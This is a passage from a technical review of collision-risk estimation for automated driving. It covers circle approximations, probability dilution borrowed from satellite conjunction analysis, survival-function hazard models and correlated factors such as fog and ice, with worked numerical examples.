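Cutting the sampling error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples. The probability of a rare collision is the hardest to estimate. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 samples contains a collision, which gives an estimate of zero. *Fast Collision Probability Estimation for Automated Driving using Multi-circular Shape Approximations* (2024) points out that an estimate from a finite number of samples is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true probability.

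A risk estimate must also weight each sample by its likelihood. In *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues simulated a car travelling 3.5 m to one side of the ego vehicle and starting to turn towards it. They tried 100 evenly spaced combinations of acceleration and turn rate, and the cars collided within three seconds in 86 of them. They warn against reading this as a risk of 86%, because the combinations were not equally likely and the ego vehicle could still avoid some of the collisions. Their measure weights each possible future by the time left to react and by its probability, which they fitted to recordings of BMW cars in ordinary traffic.

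Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, replace sampling with geometry. They cover each vehicle's rectangle with a row of equal, overlapping circles. The smallest radius that covers the whole rectangle with n circles is

radius = √((length ÷ 2n)² + (width ÷ 2)²)

For a car 5 m long and 2.2 m wide, a single circle needs a radius of 2.7 m and takes in 1.6 m of empty road on each side. Three circles need a radius of only 1.4 m and stick out by 0.3 m. Two circles overlap when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii, which is a much easier test than the one for rectangles. The calculation then has four steps:

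1. For each direction and distance at which the other car's centre could lie, find the headings that would make any of its circles overlap any circle of the ego vehicle. Beyond 6.1 m, for two such cars with three circles each, no heading does.
2. Merge ranges of headings that overlap, so that no heading counts twice.
3. Calculate the probability that the other car's heading falls within the merged ranges. For a normal distribution wrapped around the circle of possible headings, a formula gives this directly.
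4. Multiply by the probability density of the position, and add up the results over a grid of directions and distances.

Because the circles cover both cars completely, the method counts every real collision, along with some near misses. If the assumed distribution is right, the method cannot underestimate the collision probability, except through small errors in summing over the grid. The size of the overestimate varies with the scene. When two cars passed in opposite lanes, using two circles per car instead of three raised the calculated probability by up to about ten percentage points, but adding a fourth circle made little difference.

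On a laptop, 10,000 Monte Carlo samples took about 23 times as long as the three-circle calculation. Sampling also made planning less reliable. Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated an overtaking manoeuvre in which the planner had to keep the collision probability at or below 0.2 (a generous limit for a real road). With 1,000 samples, eight runs from identical starting conditions produced eight different paths, and in four of them the planner at some point could not find a permissible plan. With the three-circle calculation, the planner always found a permissible plan, and identical conditions always produce the same path. Reusing the same random numbers in every run would make sampling repeatable too, but it would not remove the underestimates.

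### Adding severity

In January 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues extended the circle method from probability to expected severity, their measure of risk. Each circle stands for a section of the car, such as its front or middle, so each pair of circles can have its own severity:

severity = weight × (mass 1 × mass 2) ÷ (2 × (mass 1 + mass 2)) × speed term

The speed term is the sum of the two squared speeds for a head-on crash, the squared speed of the striking car for a side impact, and the difference between the squared speeds for a rear-end crash. In the tests, the weight was 20 when the front of one car struck the middle of the other, 5 when front struck front, and 1 for everything else.

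The speed term departs from crash physics, in which the energy available to do damage depends on the square of the closing speed. If two cars travelling at 15 and 5 m/s collide head-on, the closing speed is 20 m/s and its square is 400, but the model uses 250. If the faster car hits the slower one from behind, the closing speed is 10 m/s and its square is 100, but the model uses 200. Before weighting, the model therefore rates the head-on crash as only 1.25 times as severe as the rear-end crash, when it should be four times as severe.

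All five test cases involved two 1,000 kg cars. The simulated cars passed through each other at constant speed while the calculation tracked the risk.

| Test case | Ego vehicle | Other car | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 15 m/s | 5 m/s, oncoming | 330,000 |
| Ego vehicle hits the other's rear | 15 m/s | 5 m/s, same direction | 310,000 |
| Side impact near the ego vehicle's front | Standing | 13.9 m/s | 107,000 |
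| Side impact at the driver's door | Standing | 13.9 m/s | 121,000 |
| Side impact near the rear | Standing | 13.9 m/s | 69,000 |

The figures are weighted energies, so they are meaningful only relative to one another. Among the side impacts, the door ranks highest and the rear lowest, as the weights were meant to ensure. The first two cases look almost equal because their peaks occur after the cars have begun to pass through each other, which real cars cannot do. At first contact, the risk was 200,000 in the head-on case and 150,000 in the rear-end case.

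These tests show that the method responds to the point of impact, but they do not check the ranking against real injuries. Some of the inputs are also odd. The standard deviation of the heading is 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees, so the other car's direction is almost unknown. The side-impact calculation omits speeds above 15 m/s, where the assumed distribution puts 23% of the probability, and this lowers the estimate.

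The proof that the method overestimates applies only to the probability of collision, not its severity. When several pairs of circles overlap, the method averages their severities. If a front-to-front pair with weight 5 and a front-to-middle pair with weight 20 overlap at the same time, the average weight is 12.5. If the car then strikes the door, the correct weight is 20, so the method underestimates the severity. The resulting risk may still be too high overall, but this is not guaranteed.

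Speed is the method's clearest strength. With three circles per car, one risk estimate took 0.43 milliseconds, hardly longer than calculating the collision probability alone. At that rate, checking 20 objects at 10 future instants takes 86 milliseconds for each manoeuvre the planner considers, if the computer makes the estimates one at a time. The method also needs about 6.5 seconds of preparation, which the computer can do before the drive.

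The method is this fast partly because of its assumptions. It treats the other car's position, heading and speed as independent, although a car that is turning left both points left and moves left. It assumes that the ego vehicle's motion is known exactly. It also calculates risk for one instant at a time. If the collision probability is 0.1 at each of ten successive instants, the probability of a collision at some point can be anywhere from 0.1, if the same possible futures collide every time, to 1, if different ones do. Calculating the total risk requires a model of how risk accumulates, such as one based on the probability of surviving until a given time.

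### From sensor error to injury

Lee, Dela Cruz and Sturm (2025), in *Quantifying integrated safety risk in highly automated vehicles*, carried the calculation through to injury in a study at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. For every distance at which a car ahead might be, they multiply four probabilities:

risk at that distance = car is there × sensor detects it × ego vehicle cannot stop in time × passenger suffers serious or fatal injury

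They then sum the results over all distances. The last factor comes from a published analysis of crash recorder data and rises with impact speed, from about 0.5% at 50 km/h to 6.6% at 100 km/h.

In Lee and colleagues' main example, the ego vehicle travels at 100 km/h and measures the car ahead as 70 m away and moving at 50 km/h. The calculation assumes that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can until it stops, and that the ego vehicle reacts after about half a second on a road whose grip is uncertain. The resulting collision risk is 1.36 in a million. In a driving simulation, the ego vehicle changed lanes once the risk exceeded 10 in a million, the target level chosen by Lee and colleagues.

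A separate calculation covers a car that the sensor has missed. The ego vehicle again travels at 100 km/h, its sensor has a range of 100 m, and the undetected car is equally likely to be anywhere within that range. The ego vehicle covers 28 m in the second before its next risk calculation, so it hits the car at full speed if the car is within that distance. The risk is 2.4 in a million, higher than for the car that it can track. This figure implies that the sensor misses roughly one car in 1,000 at its maximum range. The risk is proportional to that rate, so missing one in 100 would raise it to 24 in a million, well above the target.

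Neither figure is an accident rate, because the first assumes an emergency stop, which cars ahead rarely make, and the second assumes that a car is certainly there. Lee and colleagues also set the risk from false alarms at zero and leave rear-end crashes after needless braking to future work.

In the study, the risk rose steadily as the standard deviation of the detection error increased from 1 m to 5 m. This result depends on how the study defines a collision. The ego vehicle crashes if its stopping distance equals or exceeds the distance to the other car, so the collision region has only one edge. If the vehicle is expected to stop 4 m short, the probability of a crash is almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, 0.09 with 3 m, and 0.45 with 30 m. As long as the vehicle is expected to stop short, more uncertainty can only raise the probability towards one half, which would not always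 be true if the collision region had two edges.

### Probability dilution

Suppose the ego vehicle is about to draw level with another car, and the two will collide if their lateral offset, the sideways distance between their centres, is less than 2 m in either direction. If the error in the predicted offset is normally distributed, the collision probability is the area under the bell curve between −2 m and +2 m.

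| Standard deviation | 0.3 m | 3 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted offset 1 m (collision) | Over 0.999 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Predicted offset 4 m (miss) | Almost 0 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

At a predicted offset of 1 m, the best guess is a collision. Raising the standard deviation from 0.3 m to 3 m cuts the collision probability by more than half because more of the curve lies outside the collision region. If the predicted offset is 4 m, the best guess is a miss, and raising the standard deviation at first increases the probability because part of the curve spreads into the region. The probability peaks at 0.24 when the standard deviation is about 3.8 m, then falls because the curve spreads so much that little of it lies within the 4 m wide region. With a standard deviation of 30 m, the two offsets give almost the same probability, so the measurement no longer distinguishes a hit from a miss.

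Satellite operators call this fall in calculated risk "probability dilution". They face it routinely, because a satellite measures metres across while the uncertainty in its predicted position is usually hundreds of metres. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that it occurs whenever the set of colliding positions is bounded, whatever the shape of the objects. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius of two satellites, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, even if they are heading straight for each other.

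Acting on very small probabilities is only a partial defence, because no single threshold gives a steady detection rate. The rate depends on the quality of the data. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, above which a NASA team treats an encounter as high risk. It detects 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, 65% at 20 times, and none above about 34 times.

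Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*. They simulated 10,000 predictions of an encounter in which the true miss distance was zero, the combined radius was 10 m and the standard deviation was 100 m in each direction. In 2% of cases, the calculated probability fell below 1 in 10,000, a common threshold for dismissing an encounter. An operator who took that threshold as the chance of missing a collision would underestimate it by a factor of 200. Part of the reason is that noise tends to increase the estimated miss distance. If two objects are on course to hit dead centre, almost any measurement error moves the prediction away from a hit.

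Balch and colleagues generalise the problem in what they call the false confidence theorem. An ordinary continuous probability distribution gives hardly any probability to a very small region around the true value of an unknown quantity. It therefore gives a high probability to the false statement that the true value lies outside that region. This is harmless for most small regions, since nobody asks about them, but it matters for a collision, which corresponds to a small region that people care about.

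Balch and colleagues conclude that it is generally unsafe to assign a probability to something that is already fixed but unknown, such as whether two satellites are on a collision course. Other statisticians disagree, and the usual calculation can be defended. If every true position was equally likely beforehand, about 5% of encounters with a predicted offset of 4 m and a standard deviation of 30 m would end in a collision. The calculation then correctly gives how often such a measurement precedes a crash. It does not give how often the system would raise the alarm when a crash is coming, which operators of a safety system also need to know. Even the 5% figure depends on the assumption of equal likelihood. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, warn that collision probabilities added up over many encounters may not match the long-run frequency of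 collisions, because the calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption.

### Does more uncertainty make a vehicle more careful?

Tolksdorf and colleagues (2025) report that higher uncertainty made their planner keep a greater distance from the car it was overtaking, and they list this as an advantage. This effect held at the three uncertainty levels they simulated, but it cannot hold in general because of dilution. They acknowledge in a footnote that large uncertainty lowers the collision probability even when the predicted positions overlap.

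At the paper's highest uncertainty level, the standard deviation grows to 5.5 m by the end of the planner's two-second horizon. By a rough calculation, the collision probability at that point is only about one in four even if the planner places the ego vehicle exactly where it expects the other car to be, so a limit of 0.2 rules out very little. The planner probably kept its distance because of the earlier instants in the plan, when the uncertainty was smaller and still raised the collision probability.

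In the lateral example, a limit of 0.2 stops working once the standard deviation exceeds about 8 m, because no predicted offset, not even zero, gives a collision probability above it. A limit of 0.01 fails only above about 160 m. Cars are much less exposed to dilution than satellites because their position errors are seldom many times their own size. A strict limit protects them over most of the realistic range of errors, although it may also rule out safe manoeuvres. The remaining danger is greatest when forecasting several seconds ahead or when sensors are degraded.

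Those two sources of uncertainty call for different treatment. Balch and colleagues give the example of two satellites on a certain collision course, one of which fires a thruster in a random direction. The bigger the random push, the less likely the collision, so dilution is correct here. Recalculating the same orbits from worse data can also lower the calculated probability, but it doesn't make the satellites any safer. Driving involves both cases. If another driver has yet to decide what to do, a wider spread of possible paths can make a collision at one spot less likely. Dirt on a sensor's lens makes the other car's measured position less certain but doesn't change where the car is.

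The Gaussian risk measure described by Eggert and Puphal has the same property. It assumes that uncertainty grows with time, so even when the predicted paths of two cars cross exactly, the calculated probability that they meet falls as the forecast reaches further ahead, roughly with the square root of time. The fall may be reasonable when drivers have time to change course. But a tracker's variance usually combines sensor noise with unpredictable driving, so a planner that receives only the total can't determine how much of the fall is justified.

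A related effect occurs in the DLR calculation for undetected cars. Lee and colleagues found that a longer sensor range lowers the risk, but some of that reduction comes from their assumption that the missed car could be anywhere within range. Doubling the range doubles the length of road where the car could be, which halves the calculated probability that it is in the 28 m just ahead, even though the sensor's range does not affect where cars actually are.

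### Remedies

*CA Risk Assessment Approaches* (Hejduk and Snow, 2018) reviews several replacements that satellite analysts have proposed for the diluted probability. One is to report the highest probability that any smaller uncertainty would give. For the 4 m offset with a standard deviation of 30 m, the analyst shrinks the standard deviation until the probability peaks, and reports 0.24 instead of 0.05. The collision-warning service described in Satcat's *Pc Dilution* shows this maximum next to the ordinary figure. Using the maximum keeps the reported probability from falling as measurement error grows, but the method has no guaranteed error rate. Balch and colleagues doubt that it is reliable, although they have not ruled it out.

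Balch and colleagues prefer to ask whether a collision is still plausible rather than how probable it is. They draw a region around each satellite's predicted position that is wide enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and the operator manoeuvres whenever the two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the regions extend four standard deviations from the centre in every direction, at most 0.23% of encounters would end in a collision. Applied to the ego vehicle, the rule can only make it more careful as the data get worse. With a lateral offset of 4 m and a margin of two standard deviations, the vehicle can carry on when the standard deviation is 0.3 m, since the offset is then at least 3.4 m, but it has to act when the standard deviation is 3 m or 30 m.

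Carpenter and colleagues reach a similar result with a statistical test. They start from the hypothesis that a collision is coming and reject it only if the measurement would be very surprising in that case. In the lateral example, the predicted offset is 4 m, and the closest true offset that would mean a collision is 2 m. The test calculates how often noise alone would produce an error of at least 2 m in either direction. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, this practically never happens, so the vehicle may continue. With 3 m it happens 50% of the time, and with 30 m it happens 95% of the time, so a collision remains plausible in both cases. These percentages are not collision probabilities, so a planner cannot multiply them by severity to obtain a risk.

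Both approaches depend on accurate standard deviations. If the radar has an unnoticed bias or the tracker treats correlated errors as independent, the region will be too small and the guarantee fails. Both also produce more false alarms, which are a problem for satellites and a worse one in traffic. With an uncertainty of 30 m, the region would overlap some object on almost any street, so a vehicle that applied the rule literally would hardly move. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, object that many proposed replacements do not go beyond theory.

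A vehicle can ease off instead of carrying on, swerving or braking hard, which gives it time to take more measurements before it reaches the other car. Balch and colleagues describe a similar approach for satellites. When operators see uncertainty regions overlap several days ahead, they sensibly collect more tracking data before deciding, which shrinks the regions. For a car, extra measurements help with noise and with objects at the edge of the sensors' range, but not with a constant bias or a lens that stays dirty.

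## How is risk added up when hazards change over time?

Easing off takes several seconds, and the danger changes during that time. The slower car may brake and then pull away, and the hidden crossing matters only while the ego vehicle is close to it. To compare manoeuvres, the planner needs one risk figure for the whole period. It cannot simply add up the collision probabilities at each instant, because a vehicle can crash at a later moment only if it has not already crashed.

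### Counting each crash once

Suppose a parked car stands close to the ego vehicle's planned path, and sensor noise leaves ten equally likely places where it could be. In one of them, the two vehicles' outlines overlap for three seconds of the prediction. A computer that checks ten instants per second finds a collision probability of 0.1 at each of 30 instants. The true probability of a crash is also 0.1, because only one of the ten places leads to a crash. Adding up the instants gives 3, which is impossible for a probability. Treating the instants as independent gives 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96, and checking twice as often raises this to 0.998 even though the actual risk is unchanged. Taking the highest value is right here, but it is too low when crashes occur at different instants in different possible futures.

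*Severity Estimation for Risk-based Motion Planning* (Müller, 2023), a dissertation written in cooperation with the Honda Research Institute, reviews the research literature and finds planners that use each of the three shortcuts. Taking the maximum works well when uncertainty is small, but it badly underestimates the risk when the possible positions are widely spread. Summing the risks or treating them as independent chances tends to overestimate the total, for example in static scenes with a lot of sensor noise, where both methods count the same collision repeatedly.

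### From an event rate to a survival function

The remedy is to work with an event rate, which is the probability of a crash per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The survival function is the probability that no crash has happened up to a given time. Over a short time step it shrinks by the chance of a crash in that step:

survival after the step = survival before it × (1 − rate × length of step)

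With a constant rate of 0.1 per second and steps of a tenth of a second, three seconds contain 30 steps, and survival is 0.99³⁰, or 0.740. Ever shorter steps bring the result to 0.741, which is the exponential function:

survival up to time t = exp(−rate × t)

The probability of a crash within the three seconds is therefore 0.259, not the 0.3 found by multiplying rate by time. The gap grows as the rate rises. At a rate of 0.5 per second, multiplying gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, while the survival function gives a crash probability of 0.78.

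If the rate changes, the period can be cut into stretches with a nearly constant rate in each. The survival probabilities of the stretches multiply, so their exponents add:

survival up to time t = exp(−area under the rate curve from 0 to t)

If the crash rate is 0.1 per second for one second, 0.4 for the next and 0.1 for a third, the area under the rate curve is 0.6 and the probability of survival is 0.549. The probability that the crash happens in a given short step is the rate at that moment times the length of the step times the probability of surviving until then. These products can be added because each one covers only futures in which no crash has happened yet.

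### The escape rate

Eggert and Puphal, of the Honda Research Institute in Germany, built a risk measure on this mathematics, which they published in 2018. Their total event rate is a sum:

total rate = escape rate + collision rate + loss-of-control rate + …

The collision rate depends on how close two vehicles will be at each future moment if both keep their present speed and direction:

collision rate = maximum rate × exp(−steepness × distance)

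The loss-of-control rate covers taking a curve too fast, and engineers can add rates for other dangers. The rates can be summed because two events almost never happen in the same short time step. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3 per second and a step of a hundredth of a second, the chance of both events happening in one step is 3 in a million.

The escape rate stands for everything that makes the prediction obsolete. If a constant-speed forecast shows a collision in ten seconds, somebody will probably brake, steer or accelerate before then, and that collision will not happen. An escape ends the forecast just as a crash does, but without harm. The risk is the probability that a harmful event comes before an escape:

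risk = sum over all future steps of (harmful rate × length of step × survival)

where "harmful rate" leaves out the escape rate but "survival" includes it.

Now suppose the forecast contains a certain collision at time T and no other danger. Until T only the escape rate acts, so the probability of still being on the predicted course is exp(−T × escape rate). At T the collision claims everything that remains, which gives

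risk = exp(−T × escape rate)

With an escape rate of 0.2 per second, a prediction lasts five seconds on average. A collision predicted with certainty six seconds ahead, as with the slower car on the rainy street, then has a risk of 0.30. The risk is 0.67 at two seconds and 0.90 at half a second. The formula thus turns time to collision (TTC) into a number between 0 and 1 and gives a reason to count distant dangers for less.

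However, a constant escape rate is a crude model of avoidance. If the ego vehicle is closing on a stationary car at 15 m/s with half a second left, it would need to brake at 15 m/s² to stop in time, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. The formula still gives a 10% chance of escape. The model also treats every escape as harmless, whereas a real driver who departs from the forecast can cause a crash that was not in it, for instance by swerving into the next lane. The collision rate accounts for some of this risk, because it stays above zero when vehicles pass close to each other, but it barely accounts for swerves from further away.

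### Competing hazards

For a stretch in which all rates are constant, the sum has a short formula:

crash probability = survival at start × (harmful rate ÷ total rate) × (1 − exp(−total rate × duration))

If the escape rate stays at 0.2 per second and following the slower car in the rain adds a hazard of 0.1 per second for three seconds, the total rate is 0.3 per second and the risk is ⅓ × (1 − exp(−0.9)), or 0.198. Passing the van adds a hazard of 0.3 per second, but only from one second to two seconds ahead. The risk from this hazard alone is 0.193, after allowing for the 18% chance of an escape before the hazard begins.

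When both hazards are present, the calculation runs through three stretches:

| Stretch | Harmful rate per second | Total rate per second | Survival at start | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.086 |
| 1 to 2 s | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| 2 to 3 s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.407 | 0.035 |
| Whole period | | | | 0.344 |

The combined risk of 0.344 is less than the sum of the separate risks, 0.391, because the hazards compete. A crash with the slower car at 0.8 seconds, for example, rules out a crash at the van. Following the slower car contributes 0.177 to the combined risk instead of 0.198, and passing the van contributes 0.167 instead of 0.193. Adding the rates assumes they are known at each moment. Hidden factors that raise several rates together, such as poor grip, need further treatment.

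The calculation so far gives the probability of a crash, but planning also requires its severity. *The Foresighted Driver* (Eggert, Klingelschmitt and Damerow, 2015) combined the two by multiplying each event's probability by its damage. In one simulation, a single planner turned left through traffic while weighing the risks from four other cars and from losing control in the curve. The paper notes that real use would require estimating the other cars' positions and speeds from sensor data. Later systems have the same structure. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) plans a merge using separate rates and damage terms for collisions and curves. *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (2023) gives every other car its own collision rate and also discounts future discomfort by the survival function.

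When hazards compete, adding a minor one can lower the calculated risk. Suppose the van hazard has a severity of 50, so that its risk alone is 0.193 × 50, or 9.7. Now add a hazard of 1 per second during the first second that leads only to a light scrape with a severity of 1. The scrape will probably happen first, which cuts the probability of the severe crash to 0.071 and the total risk to 4.1. A planner that minimised this total would steer towards the scrape. To correct this, Müller adds the expected severity of whatever follows the first event, such as a second impact with a tree, so that the total still includes the dangers after a scrape.

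### The test on German crashes

Eggert and Puphal tested their measure on 14 real crashes from the German In-Depth Accident Study, which reconstructs the vehicles' paths over the last few seconds before a crash. Seven crashes involved one car following another, and seven happened at intersections. They altered each crash to create a near-crash and a safe pass, which made 42 scenarios in total. In the car-following cases, they shifted one path sideways so that the cars passed 7 m apart (near-crash) or 12 m apart (safe). In the intersection cases, they had one driver brake to let the other through, or had both cross at constant speed two seconds apart.

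They compared the survival measure with two others. Time to closest encounter extends TTC to cars that will narrowly miss each other. It combines the time until the cars are closest with the distance between them at that moment. The Gaussian measure uses the overlap of uncertain positions, as described in the previous section. Any value above 0.7 counted as an alarm.

| | Warning before crash, car-following | Warning before crash, intersection | False alarms in near-crashes | False alarms in safe passes |
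|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest encounter | 0.47 s | 0.45 s | 11 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Gaussian | 1.36 s | 0.85 s | 13 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Survival | 1.46 s | 1.14 s | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Plain TTC | 0.76 s | – | – | – |

The survival measure warned earliest and raised by far the fewest false alarms. In car-following, however, it warned only 0.1 seconds earlier than the Gaussian measure. The results varied much more than that from crash to crash, so seven cases are too few to establish that difference. Even the longest average warning would come too late for many drivers. *CUSP* (2026), a study of off-road navigation, uses a design value of 2.5 seconds for a driver to perceive and react to an unexpected hazard. Automatic brakes respond much faster and could use such a warning.

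The difference in false alarms is more convincing, but it depends on the threshold. In the car-following near-crashes, the survival measure peaked at 0.63 on average, time to closest encounter at 0.78 and the Gaussian measure at 0.84. A threshold of 0.7 falls between the first figure and the other two. At 0.55, the survival measure would probably have raised false alarms in most of these cases too, although it would also have warned earlier of the real crashes. Comparing the measures at thresholds that give equal warning times would have been fairer, especially because Eggert and Puphal tuned the parameters so that every measure exceeded 0.5 in near-crashes.

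The altered paths also affect which alarms count as false. An alarm about a car 7 m to the side, about two lanes away, is plainly unwanted. But if two cars at an intersection were on course to collide until one driver braked, an alarm before the braking may have been justified. All three of the survival measure's false alarms were of this second kind.

The test barely covered sensor error, because the measures used the reconstructed positions without added noise. The formula uses one steepness constant to represent sensor inaccuracy, wrong forecasts, unexpected driving and unknown vehicle sizes, so a dirty lens affects the calculated risk in the same way as an erratic driver.

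One advantage of the constant is that calculated risk can only rise as uncertainty grows, because more uncertainty means a lower steepness, which raises the collision rate at every distance above zero. The measure is therefore immune to probability dilution, the fall in calculated risk when measurements get worse. However, very poor measurements would make every nearby car look dangerous. A later Honda method, *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023), derives the collision rate from the overlap of two Gaussian position distributions. It can represent each vehicle's uncertainty explicitly, but dilution can then occur.

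### Removing the futures that have already crashed

Survival functions prevent double counting only if the rate refers to vehicles that have not yet crashed. In the parked-car example, the correct rate spikes once, at the first moment of overlap, and is zero afterwards because the other nine possible positions never lead to a crash. A rate based on distance or overlap stays high for the full three seconds.

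Müller showed how this can mislead a planner. He tested a rate model based on the overlap of the vehicles' outlines, with the ego vehicle approaching a stationary car. When the car was almost directly ahead, a detailed simulation showed that the probability of a collision rose with speed, because there was less time to move apart. The rate model's probability fell with speed, whatever the sideways distance, because a faster vehicle spends less time in the overlap. If the overlap lasts for 10 m of travel at a rate of 0.5 per second, the model's crash probability is 0.63 at 5 m/s but only 0.22 at 20 m/s. A planner that relied on this model could speed up behind another car when it ought to slow down.

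Müller and Eggert (2020), in *Time-Course Sensitive Collision Probability Model for Risk Estimation*, had already proposed a way to avoid the problem. At each time step, their model does the following:

1. It finds the part of the position distribution that would mean a collision. The share of probability in that part is the collision probability for the step.
2. It removes that part and fits a new bell curve to the rest.
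3. It multiplies the survival probability by the share that is left.
4. It moves the remaining distribution forward to the next step and starts again.

The dissertation's method also checks the path between time steps as well as the end points, so that it doesn't miss a fast car hitting an obstacle between two steps. When needed, it splits the surviving distribution into two bell curves, for example one for futures in which the other car crosses first and one for those in which it yields.

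In Müller's tests, the refined model came closest to a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples. In one test, the ego vehicle passed a stationary car with a long truck in front of it. If the ego vehicle drifted too far to the right, it would usually hit the car first, so the car partly shielded the truck. The refined model reproduced this effect, while the rate model overestimated the chance of hitting the truck. In another test, lengthening the time step made the rate model's total crash probability fall from nearly one to zero, because the forecast eventually skipped the moment of impact. The simulation's estimate hardly changed.

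The refined model still overestimated the probability at an intersection, and its estimates jump when it switches from one bell curve to two. The simulation used the same assumptions about how vehicles move as the model did, so the tests check the arithmetic of adding up risk but not the forecast of vehicle movement.

A simpler correction may be enough for short manoeuvres. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, convert the collision probability p at each instant into a rate, p ÷ (1 − p), which they put into the survival function. They tested this on 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One racing game, using 2,000 simulated paths per manoeuvre as the reference. The average error in the crash probability was 0.065, compared with 0.450 for a method that treated time steps as independent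 and 0.477 for one that took the maximum probability and modelled the cars as circles. Replacing the instantaneous probabilities with densely sampled ones reduced the error only to 0.058, so most of the remaining error probably came from how the method adds up risk over time.

Converting a probability, which has no unit, into a rate per second implicitly treats each second of overlap as roughly one new chance to collide. For the parked car, the formula gives a crash probability of 0.28, which is much better than 0.96 but still nearly three times the true value. The formula suited overtaking manoeuvres within a six-second forecast, but its error would keep growing in a traffic jam, where cars stay side by side for minutes.

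### Learning event rates from data

Weiss and Behl left rates learned from data to future work, and several studies from 2026 have taken up the idea. They divide the next few seconds into slices and train a neural network to estimate, for each slice, the probability of an event given that none has happened earlier. If q₁, q₂ and so on are these conditional probabilities, then

probability that the event falls in slice k = qₖ × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ₋₁)

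This is the survival calculation in discrete steps. It also lets the network learn from uneventful driving, which makes up nearly all recorded data. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides four seconds into 20 slices. If an event occurs in slice 8, training counts the first seven slices as survival and the eighth as an event, and ignores the rest. A recording without an event counts as 20 slices of survival. *CUSP* uses uneventful recordings in the same way, and it gives an event full weight only if the vehicle tilted much more than in normal driving.

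Crashes are too rare to supply enough examples, so Luo and colleagues also count hard braking and swerving as events. They combine the learned timing with the safety margin each situation requires, calculated from reaction time, closing speed and available braking. The network can adjust that margin by at most a factor of two. On crash data held back from training, a randomly chosen crash scored higher than a randomly chosen safe drive 79% of the time. The best older measure they tested, a version of TTC that accounts for turning, reached 69%, and guessing would give 50%.

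The learned event rate did not produce that advantage. When Luo and colleagues trained the same system without data on event timing, it separated crashes from safe drives slightly better, at 82%. The timing data did help with near misses. In crash-free drives, it raised the rank correlation between the system's scores and the harshness of evasive manoeuvres from 0.08 to 0.28. That is still weak, and a fixed rule for safe distances reached 0.36.

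A planner could not use this score on the road, because it is calculated from what every vehicle did over the full four seconds. The network's outputs also overstate event rates, because training gives rare events extra weight in inverse proportion to their frequency. If one road user in ten is involved in an event within four seconds, that weighting alone would raise a typical estimate from 10% to about 64%. These estimates can be used to rank drives, but multiplying them by severity would greatly overstate the risk unless developers first rescaled them using observed frequencies.

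Learned models also need to distinguish between being in a dangerous state and entering it for the first time. *TriDrive* (2026), which forecasts events such as a driver taking their hands off the wheel, estimates the probability that each state begins and the probability that it ends. Suppose a state has a 10% chance of beginning in each step and, once present, a 50% chance of ending. After ten steps, the probability of being in that state is about 17%, but the probability of having entered it at least once is 65%. Either figure may be useful for tracking a driver's hands, but only the second matters for a crash, because a crash cannot be undone.

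## How should several partly unknown risk factors be combined?

Event rates depend on conditions such as fog and road grip, which the vehicle measures poorly or not at all. One such condition often raises several rates at once, so a calculation that handles the factors separately and combines them at the end can be badly wrong, even if every separate figure is right.

### Factors that get worse together

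Suppose fog is present 5% of the time. In fog, perception misses objects 10 times as often as in clear weather, and hazards are 4 times as frequent. If risk is proportional to both, an engineer might average each factor over the year and multiply the averages:

average miss rate = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the clear-weather rate

average hazard rate = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15 times the clear-weather rate

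product = 1.45 × 1.15 = 1.67 times the clear-weather risk

But misses and hazards peak at the same time. In fog the risk is 10 × 4 = 40 times the clear-weather risk, so the true average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.95 times the clear-weather risk

Multiplying the averages gives little more than half the true figure. It also does not show that fog causes two thirds of the total risk in a twentieth of the time. The true average minus the product of the averages is called the covariance, and it is positive when two factors tend to be high together. It can also be negative. If other drivers slowed down so much in fog that hazards became half as frequent, the true average would be 1.20, while multiplying the averages would give 1.41.

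Shared causes of this kind are common. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They point out that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the car's stopping distance. A slippery road can also disable both a function and its safeguard. For example, if a car is supposed to brake to a halt when its steering control fails, ice can cause the steering failure and also prevent the car from stopping.

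### Why the average of a hidden factor misleads

Fog is at least visible. Ice often isn't, so the vehicle has to work with a probability. Suppose 5% of winter roads are icy, and a sensor detects ice 80% of the time when it is there and reports it falsely 10% of the time when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the chance of ice after a reading:

chance of ice = (prior chance of ice × chance of this reading on ice) ÷ overall chance of this reading

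After a "no ice" reading, the probability of ice is (0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 1.2%. After an "ice" reading, it is about 30%, because most roads are dry and false alarms on them outnumber correct detections.

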